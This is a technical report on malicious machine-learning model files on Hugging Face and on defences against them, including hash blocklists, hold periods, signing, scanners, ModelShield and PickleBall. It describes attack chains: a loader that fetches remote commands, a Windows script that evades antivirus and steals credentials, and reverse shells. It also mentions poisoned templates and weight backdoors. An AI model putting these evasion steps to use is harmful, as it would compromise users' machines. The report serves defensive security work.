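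In most of these cases, Hugging Face removed the models within a day or two of the report. A blocklist entry that arrives after the removal no longer affects downloads from Hugging Face, but it can still stop copies elsewhere. Düzgün's article also named a copy of one GGUF model on Ollama, another service for downloading and running models. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that copy still available on 29 November, with 173 downloads, when all five Hugging Face repositories were already disabled. Its SHA-256 matched the one Düzgün had published, so a product with that hash on its list could have blocked the file two days after the article appeared, even though it came from a different registry.

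### Open-OSS/privacy-filter

According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text, in late April 2026. Within about two weeks, an imitation, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, topped Hugging Face's trending list.

The copied model card linked to OpenAI's genuine documentation. HiddenLayer found that `loader.py` first printed fake training output to look like an ordinary loading script. It then fetched a command from jsonkeeper.com, a public site for sharing text, and ran it in a hidden window. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

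On Windows, the command downloaded a second script, `update.bat`. This script requested administrator rights, downloaded the final program, and excluded it from Microsoft's antivirus scans. It then started the program through a scheduled task and deleted the task moments later. The final program, about a megabyte in size, copied saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, browser cookies, and Discord data, took screenshots, and sent everything to the attacker's server. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and change every password stored on it.

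HiddenLayer considers the repository's 244,000 downloads inflated. If only 1% were genuine, that would still be 2,440 downloads, about as many as Düzgün's five GGUF models had in total.

HiddenLayer published its first warning on the afternoon of 7 May, while the repository was still trending, and added anthfu's six repositories the next day. The table below shows what a list of SHA-256 hashes could have blocked at each point.

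| Date | Event | What a hash list could have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | anthfu uploads six repositories with one version of `loader.py` | Nothing, because nobody had reported the file |
| 6 or 7 May | Open-OSS/privacy-filter appears with another version of `loader.py` | Nothing; even an entry for anthfu's version would not have matched |
| 7 May | HiddenLayer finds Open-OSS/privacy-filter | Copies of its `loader.py`, but not the six earlier repositories |
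| 8 May | HiddenLayer's updated report lists both hashes | Copies of both versions |

By 8 May, Hugging Face had disabled access to Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The hashes were then most useful for searching laptops and company caches.

Both versions of `loader.py` fetched their command from the same page on jsonkeeper.com. A web gateway that blocked this page would have disrupted the attack from all seven repositories, including any version of the loader that HiddenLayer never saw. Blocking the whole site would also affect its legitimate users, so the gateway would have to decrypt traffic to recognise the page. But the page's address, like the hashes, was not available as an indicator in April.

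If the attacker edited the page to deliver a different program, an entry for `loader.py` would keep working, but an entry for the password stealer would cover only the old program.

### What coverage figures measure

JFrog reports that its catalogue has information about 97.1 percent of Hugging Face models. The share of malicious models it has found could be much lower, because a scanner could examine every file on Hugging Face and fail to recognise any of the malicious ones. Calculating that share would require a complete list of the malicious models on Hugging Face, which nobody has.

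The share of models covered can also differ from the share of downloads covered. The AI Wire reports that 1.5 percent of repositories receive 99.2 percent of downloads. If JFrog covers all of those repositories, it covers more than 99 percent of downloads. Its coverage of malicious models could be lower than 97.1 percent, since new and obscure repositories are the most likely to lack a record.

Popular models can lack scan results too. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified in popular new repositories, 685 had no valid result from Hugging Face's pickle scanner. One of these files belonged to an IBM model with 2.6 million downloads a month.

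Qin and colleagues also compared four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files. They calculated each scanner's miss rate only from the files it managed to scan. The third column below, derived from their rates, counts unscanned malicious files as misses.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | Malicious files flagged, of 92 | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 76 (83%) | 4.9% |
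| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 84 (91%) | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 82 (89%) | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 92 (100%) | 0.7% |

PickleScan's miss rate in the paper is zero, but that figure excludes about eight malicious files that PickleScan could not scan. A proxy that refuses any file its scanner cannot read would block these files too.

DITTO's perfect score comes from its own developers, who also assembled the test files and included a type of attack they had discovered. The score also depends on the language model that DITTO uses to judge suspicious code. When the team switched to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, which the team described as obvious demonstrations rather than harmful attacks. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

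A good scanner is only one of several conditions for blocking a malicious model. Suppose a company's employees try to download malicious models 1,000 times. Each condition below holds for the given share of the downloads that met all the previous conditions. The shares are illustrative.

| Condition | Assumed share | Downloads remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The request goes through the proxy | 90% | 900 |
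| The vendor has scanned the model | 97% | 873 |
| The scan recognised it as malicious | 80% | 698 |
| The request comes after the listing | 50% | 349 |

share stopped = 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.80 × 0.50 ≈ 35%

Raising the vendor's coverage from 97 to 100 percent would increase the result by only one percentage point, to 36 percent. Perfect detection would bring it to 44 percent, and listing every detected model before its first download would bring it to 70 percent. In this example, the company would therefore gain most from shortening the exposure window.

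The share of downloads that come after listing could easily be lower than 50 percent. Fake accounts can push a model up the trending list, so most of its downloads may come in the first few hours. If only 5 percent came after listing, the proxy would stop 3.5 percent of the model's downloads.

### Hold periods

A hold period blocks any file until a set time after its publication. JFrog Curation has an "immaturity policy" that holds new versions for 14 days. This gives the vendor two weeks, rather than hours, to list a malicious model before any of the company's employees can download it.

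A 14-day hold would have covered four of the six cases above with days to spare. For the anthfu repositories, it would have ended on 8 May, the same day HiddenLayer's updated report listed them, so the outcome would have depended on which came first. A seven-day hold would have released them on 1 May. Either hold would have ended more than seven months before the nullifAI models were listed.

Waiting does nothing to the file itself. If nobody examines a malicious model during the hold, it is exactly as dangerous on day 15 as on day 1, and the proxy will deliver it. Suppose the chance that somebody identifies it is p on each day. The chance that this happens within d days is:

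1 − (1 − p)^d

If a malicious model has a 10 percent chance of being listed each day, a 14-day hold catches 77 percent of malicious models and a seven-day hold catches 52 percent. If the daily chance is 1 percent, the 14-day hold catches only 13 percent, and if it is zero, a hold of any length catches none.

The daily chance of detection probably falls sharply after the first scan, since the same scanner with the same rules will return the same result the next day. Later detection requires an updated scanner, an analyst who takes an interest, or a victim who reports the problem. HiddenLayer found the anthfu repositories through their connection to Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a different model that had attracted attention. Without that model, the repositories might well have remained undetected through a 14-day hold.

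If infected users are the ones who reveal new malware, a hold shifts the risk to people who don't use one. Holds would also become less effective as more companies adopted them, because fewer people would run new models in the first two weeks.

The hold should restart with every revision. An attacker like Mir2k can upload a file and make it dangerous later, and a hold counted only from the repository's creation would let the changed file through at once. The start date should come from the registry's upload records, because a Git commit's date comes from the author's computer and may be false.

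A hold does not delay most downloads. The AI Wire reports that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and that 13 of the 25 date from 2022. But the newest large models attract the most attention in the weeks after release, when researchers want to test them. A 14-day hold in early May would probably have delayed OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter as well as the fake.

Holds can also delay repairs, because when a publisher replaces a hostile file with a clean one, the clean revision has to wait too. Curation can automatically replace a blocked package with the newest version that complies with policy. It is unclear how well this works for models, whose commit IDs have no order.

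### Allowlists of approved hashes

An allowlist of file hashes removes the exposure window for unknown files, because the proxy refuses every file that nobody has approved. It would have blocked both versions of `loader.py`, whether or not any vendor knew about them.

A list of trusted publishers, such as the one in Cloudsmith's example policies, is easier to maintain than a list of approved hashes but weaker. In a 2025 paper on model signing, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues cite an investigation that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could let attackers upload malicious models under other people's names. A proxy that required an approved hash would refuse those models.

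The main drawback is that somebody has to review and approve each new revision, and employees have to wait until that happens. The 1.5 percent of repositories that account for nearly all downloads number about 44,000, far too many to review by hand, although a single company needs only a small fraction of them. A company with forty approved models might manage this easily, but a research laboratory that tries dozens of new models a week would probably give up or grant so many exceptions that the list would offer little protection.

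The reviewer also needs a reliable way to judge a file. If the reviewer only runs the same scanner that missed the nullifAI models, the allowlist will include whatever that scanner misses. Approval should cover scripts and configuration files as well as weights, since any of them can start an attack.

### Scanning on request

A proxy can scan a file when an employee first requests it, instead of relying on a vendor's earlier scan. This removes the wait for the next scheduled scan and the feed update. In the example of 1,000 downloads, the second and fourth shares would both become 100 percent, raising the result from 35 to 72 percent (0.90 × 0.80).

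The employee has to wait instead, because the scan can't finish until the weights have downloaded. At one gigabit per second, the 5-gigabyte weights of `example-org/reader` take 40 seconds to download. The scan can be quick. On a laptop, DITTO took 4.2 seconds per file on average, and the three older scanners took about 0.2 seconds.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because no analyst confirms the result before the proxy acts. In Qin and colleagues' test, a proxy that used PickleScan would have refused more than a quarter of the harmless pickle files. The company could let employees appeal to an analyst, but this would bring back the verification delay, and the delay would apply to harmless models as well as malicious ones.

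Scanning on request misses anything the scanner does not recognise. It also examines only the files the employee downloads, so it might detect that `loader.py` contacts a website but could not identify the program the attacker would deliver next week.

### Publisher signatures

A digital signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes signing models with Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software.

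The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links this identity to a new signing key and typically expires after 10 minutes. The publisher's computer hashes all the model's files, signs the result and records the signature in a public log that only accepts additions. A user's computer computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. The user has to specify which identity to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs and checks models this way.

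If a mirror altered a signed model, the signature check would fail. Someone who took over an abandoned Hugging Face account name also could not produce the old owner's signature, provided the signing identity was separate from the account. Publishers who watch the public log can notice signatures they did not make.

A signature doesn't show that a model is safe, and Meiklejohn and colleagues say that users learn nothing about what a model does from signing alone. Mir2k could have validly signed both GGUF models. Signing would have helped against Open-OSS/privacy-filter only if OpenAI had signed the original and the user's software had required OpenAI's signature. A user who believed that Open-OSS was the right publisher would have set the software to expect the wrong identity.

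Signing is cheap for small models. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured these times on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory:

| Model | Size | Time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 GB | 1.4 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

The time needed to hash and sign a model jumps once the model no longer fits in the server's memory and the disk becomes the bottleneck. Signing takes about half a second, and hashing takes the rest. A user who verifies a model has to hash it too, but checking the signature adds only about 6 milliseconds.

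Adoption has been a bigger obstacle than speed. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing fewer than 2 percent of models used this option. PyPI dropped a similar feature after few publishers adopted it and many signatures could not be verified. Sigstore removes one cause of the problem because publishers don't have to manage a long-lived key.

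Some large publishers now sign their models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but that checking the signatures during download is still manual. It also describes an add-on that automates the check for models running on Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. A company that blocked every unsigned model today would lose access to most of the models on Hugging Face.

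A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack through templates and settings files, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and checking the signature before each use prevents the attack. According to the paper, publishers on open registries rarely do this because they regard these as files they may need to edit.

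Many people run a quantised copy made by someone other than the model's original publisher. Quantisation changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem the "verifiability gap". The AI Wire counts 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, of which Qwen published 54. Even if Qwen signed all 54, users of the other 99.8 percent would have to trust someone else's signature or run an unsigned file.

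## Altered copies of listed files

A SHA-256 entry in a blocklist stops matching after any change to the file, deliberate or not. The two sentences below differ only by a full stop, yet their hashes look unrelated:

```
The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog
d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592

The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog.
ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c
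```

The hashes match in only one of their 64 characters, while two random values would match in about four, so nobody could tell from the hashes alone that the sentences were nearly identical.

### Everyday changes to model files

People alter model files for many ordinary reasons. Every operation in the table produces a file with a new SHA-256, but some leave the original pickle's hostile code in place and others remove it.

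| Operation | Hostile code from the original pickle |
|---|---|
| Repacking the archive, for example with different compression | Kept, because the pickle inside stays the same |
| Loading the model in PyTorch and saving it again | Usually dropped, but it runs during loading |
| Splitting the weights into shards | Usually dropped if the tool loads and re-saves the model |
| Converting to safetensors | Dropped, but it may run during the conversion |
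| Quantising to GGUF | Dropped, with the same risk; a chat template may carry over |

Re-saving a PyTorch model usually removes malicious code because Python calls the attacker's function once and keeps only what it returns. PyTorch then saves the model without the call. A Keras Lambda layer normally survives re-saving because it is part of the network.

Converting a pickle file to safetensors is risky because the converter has to open the pickle first. HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to demonstrate an attack on safetensors, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. The attack exploited the conversion step rather than the format itself.

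If a hash check misses a repacked copy of a malicious model, the file that gets through is as dangerous as the original. Missing a safetensors copy of the model's weights is probably harmless.

### From baller423 to star23

Attackers also re-upload similar code under new names. Shortly after the model baller423/goober2 was removed, JFrog found its reverse-shell script in star23/baller13, with only the server's IP address and port changed. Users reported another model from the star23 account, star23/baller8, as dangerous, and Hugging Face blocked it.

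The script that Zhao and colleagues printed from star23/baller10 works the same way as goober2 and uses the same port, but some of its functions have shorter names. Someone may have edited the code between uploads, or the researchers may have shortened it to fit the page.

A list with goober2's file hash, repository name and IP address would have missed both baller10 and baller13. Blocking the star23 account would have stopped both, but only after someone had connected the account to the attack. A rule that detected scripts giving a remote server a command shell could have matched all three models.

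### What each indicator costs to change

In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security specialist David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker. File hashes cause the least, followed by IP addresses, domain names, traces on networks and computers, the attacker's tools, and the attacker's general methods, which cause the most. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for building better detection rules that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense based on this ranking.

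The table applies the ranking to malicious models.

| Indicator | Place in the ranking | What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Lowest | Upload a changed file | The two versions of `loader.py` in the Open-OSS/privacy-filter campaign |
| Repository name | Not ranked | Open a new account | baller423, then probably star23 |
| IP address | Second-lowest | Use another server | goober2 and baller13 |
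| Code pattern | Second-highest ("tools") | Rewrite the program | The reverse shell shared by goober2 and baller13 |
| Behaviour | Highest | Find another way to attack | GGUF models that ask the user to paste a command |

Bianco originally left hashes out because he thought them useless for detecting attacks, and added them only after readers kept asking. He later tested this view in *Stop Using Hashes for Detection (and When You Should Use Them)* (2022), using 11.3 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal in 2021 and that at least five antivirus products had flagged as malicious. Of these files, 91.81 percent had a single submitter, and 0.33 percent had more than ten. A company that receives a hash from somebody else is therefore unlikely to find that file on its own network.

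This result probably understates the value of hashes for models. Ordinary malware often reaches each victim as a slightly different file, but a registry gives everyone who requests the same revision the same bytes. One entry could have matched all 108 downloads of the fake Qwen2 model. Bianco also accepts using hashes to find more copies of malware that a company already has. Administrators do this when they search laptops and caches for a listed model.

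Repository names are also hard to place in the ranking. An attacker can open a new account for free, but loses a trending repository's position and likes by abandoning it. Blocking a popular name can therefore hurt the attacker more than blocking an obscure one.

### Hashing the inner pickle

For a PyTorch file, a vendor could list the SHA-256 of the small pickle inside the ZIP archive instead of that of the whole archive. The entry would still match if someone repacked the archive or changed the weights, as long as the network description and hostile code in the pickle stayed the same.

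Hashing the pickle separately takes little computation, even for very large models. A program can find the pickle through the archive's index and hash only that part, which might be a few hundred kilobytes out of 5 gigabytes. Antivirus researchers have long hashed the files inside other kinds of packages. *FirmwareDroid* (2021), a study of Android phones' built-in software, computed separate hashes for each app package and the files inside it.

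False matches are practically impossible because a clean model would need the same pickle, including the hostile code, but misses are common. The inner pickles of goober2 and baller13 have different hashes because the code includes the server's address. A tool that understood only ZIP would also have found nothing to hash in the fake Qwen2 model, which, according to Ali and Case, came in an older PyTorch format based on TAR archives.

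### Similarity hashes

A similarity hash gives similar values for similar files. The widely used program ssdeep cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the content, much as Xet does with chunks. It hashes each piece and joins the short results into a digest. To compare two files, it counts the edits needed to turn one digest into the other and converts the count to a score from 0 to 100, as *SIREN* (2025) explains. TLSH summarises byte patterns across the file. It gives a distance, which is 0 for an exact match and higher for less similar files, according to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025).

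Fuzzy hashing suits programs of a few megabytes better than models. An ssdeep digest has at most 148 characters, as *Combining AI and AM* (2022) notes, so each character of a 5-gigabyte file's digest would have to represent at least 34 megabytes on average. If an attacker added a two-kilobyte script to a popular model, the malicious copy and the clean original would have almost the same digest, and a proxy that blocked everything similar to the malicious copy would also block the original.

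Fine-tuning causes the opposite mistake. It can slightly change nearly every weight, and so every piece that ssdeep hashes, so ssdeep might find no similarity between two models with the same hostile code. ssdeep also cannot compare files of very different sizes, because both digests must use the same block size, according to *BCD* (2021).

A similarity hash of only the code that a scanner extracts from the model would avoid most of these problems. The scripts in goober2 and baller13 differ by one address and one port, so TLSH should give them very similar hashes. TLSH needs more than 50 bytes of input, and both scripts are well over that. However, two harmless scripts that start from the same template could also look alike, so a close match is better used to alert an analyst than to block a download.

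All of this is inference, because no one seems to have published a test of similarity hashes on model files. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (Prasad and Chawla, 2026) compared such methods on large public datasets, but for ordinary malware rather than model files.

### Content signatures

A content signature, such as those ClamAV uses, matches every file that contains a certain pattern. Many analysts write their signatures for YARA, a tool that searches files for combinations of text and bytes, as Zhao and colleagues did for MalHug. A rule that describes the structure of goober2's script but omits its address would also match baller13.

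Searching all 5 gigabytes of a large model is slow and can produce matches by chance. In that much random data, a given four-byte pattern would occur about once and an eight-byte pattern almost never. Weights are not completely random, but they can also contain chance matches. A scanner can avoid these by searching only pickles, scripts and settings files.

Scanners that look for dangerous function names work on a similar principle. Ali and Case tested four of them on 25 altered files, which they made using published techniques for hiding hostile code in pickle-type models. All 25 had the same harmful effect, reading a private login key. ModelScan detected 9 of the files, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19. Most misses came from packaging the scanners couldn't open. The files were deliberately difficult cases, so detection rates for ordinary malicious models should be higher.

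### Rules on what a model does

Ali and Case's system, ModelShield, loads each model, runs it on made-up input and records the model's requests to the operating system. It also tracks which part of the loading or running process caused each request, to separate the model's actions from PyTorch's normal activity. It then compares the model's actions with 195 patterns. One pattern matches when the model opens a credentials file, reads it, connects to an outside server and sends data. Opening the file alone does not trigger an alert.

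ModelShield detected all 25 altered pickle-type files and four TensorFlow models that misused normal operations. Repackaging the code or starting it from a different function did not prevent detection, because the code still had to read the key.

The main weakness is that harmful behaviour has to occur during the test. Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on a collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle-based models. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, had assembled it to test a defence of their own. ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the 84 malicious files:

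- 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield considers harmful, and 16 of these only printed text.
- Nine needed Windows or software that was missing from the test computer. ModelShield caught five of them once Ali and Case had installed the missing packages.
- Four were broken or lacked a file they needed.
- One was `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin`, the harmless file that Qin and colleagues left out of their own collection.

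Many of these misses are demonstrations that would do little harm, but the Windows programs could be dangerous on a different computer. Code that waits for a particular date or input would also escape detection.

Zero false alarms on 252 harmless files is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be around 1 percent. At that rate, most alerts across a whole registry would be wrong. ModelShield's results on new uploads are more informative about misses. In a sample of 10,000 models, four static scanners together flagged 565, and Ali and Case confirmed eight of those as malicious. ModelShield had missed three of the eight.

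Running models is slower than reading them. ModelShield took 12.3 seconds for the median model and under 36 seconds for 90 percent of models, excluding downloads. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,900 models a day, nearly twice Hugging Face's recent net daily growth. Ali and Case limited files to 5 gigabytes and gave up after five minutes, so the largest files would need a different setup.

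Testing only the loading step would save time but miss models that act only when someone uses them. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face in spring 2026, 19 were of this kind. By 19 August, it had found 105 more, including a fake language model called antarge/minilm-finetuned. ModelShield found that one within an hour of its upload, but Hugging Face had already counted 126 downloads.

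### PickleBall

PickleBall, a defence by Kellas and colleagues, limits what a pickle may do on the user's computer, whereas the other methods try to recognise hostile code. It therefore doesn't depend on the file's hash or on anyone having seen the file before.

PickleBall needs to know which software library the model is for. It reads the library's source code and works out which functions and classes a normal model of that type needs:

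1. It starts with the class that represents the model.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall adds the function that this method names to the list of permitted calls.
3. Otherwise, it permits the class itself and examines its subclasses and the types of data it holds.
4. It repeats this for each new class until there are none left.

When a user opens a model, PickleBall blocks calls to any function that isn't on its list of allowed functions. If the pickle refers to an unlisted function without calling it, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the model uses it. This lets some harmless models work even when the list is incomplete.

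The table shows how PickleBall and other tools performed on the same 336 files, as reported by Kellas and colleagues and Ali and Case.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious files stopped, of 84 | Harmless files stopped, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Lists of dangerous and safe functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Dangerous functions and other patterns | 82 | 91 |
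| Fickling | Short list of safe functions | 2 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | Four types of system request | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Patterns of behaviour | 47 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One list of safe functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A list of safe functions for each library | 84 | 51 |

Ali and Case report that Fickling could not read PyTorch archives. But Qin and colleagues' collection includes 83 of the same 84 malicious files, and Fickling flagged at least 73 of those. The two teams probably used different versions or settings, so the failure Ali and Case report reflects their test more than the tool.

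PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models, or 79.8 percent, compared with 157 for PyTorch's restricted loader. The gain came from four libraries whose models the restricted loader could not open at all. One was Flair, a text-analysis library, for which PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models. YOLO image models accounted for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mainly because their files used inconsistent names for the same parts.

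PickleBall increased loading time by only 2.62 percent on average, and preparing a library's list took at most 30 seconds. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

The perfect score against malicious files calls for some caution, because earlier scanners had already found 82 of the 84 files, and all 84 called functions that ordinary models don't need. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but could not rule one out.

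### Formats that store only numbers

Safetensors offers a stronger guarantee than PickleBall because its files cannot call functions at all. It therefore needs no list of permitted functions or analysis of the library. But the format cannot store the complex Python objects that some libraries save with their models, so those libraries would have to change to use it.

Pickle is now less common among new models but still widespread among older ones. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9 percent of the popular repositories they studied contained a pickle file in March 2025, while Qin and colleagues found one in 9.3 percent of newer repositories.

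Many publishers keep the pickle after adding a safetensors version, and repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month in Kellas and colleagues' study. People who fine-tune a language model sometimes publish safetensors weights with a separate pickle that records the training settings. A company that allows safetensors therefore has to check every file in the repository, not just the weights.

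Neither PickleBall nor safetensors protects against a backdoor in the weights or a hostile script in the same repository, such as the `loader.py` in Open-OSS/privacy-filter. A company can reduce the risk from scripts by leaving `trust_remote_code` off and running any script it needs on an isolated machine.
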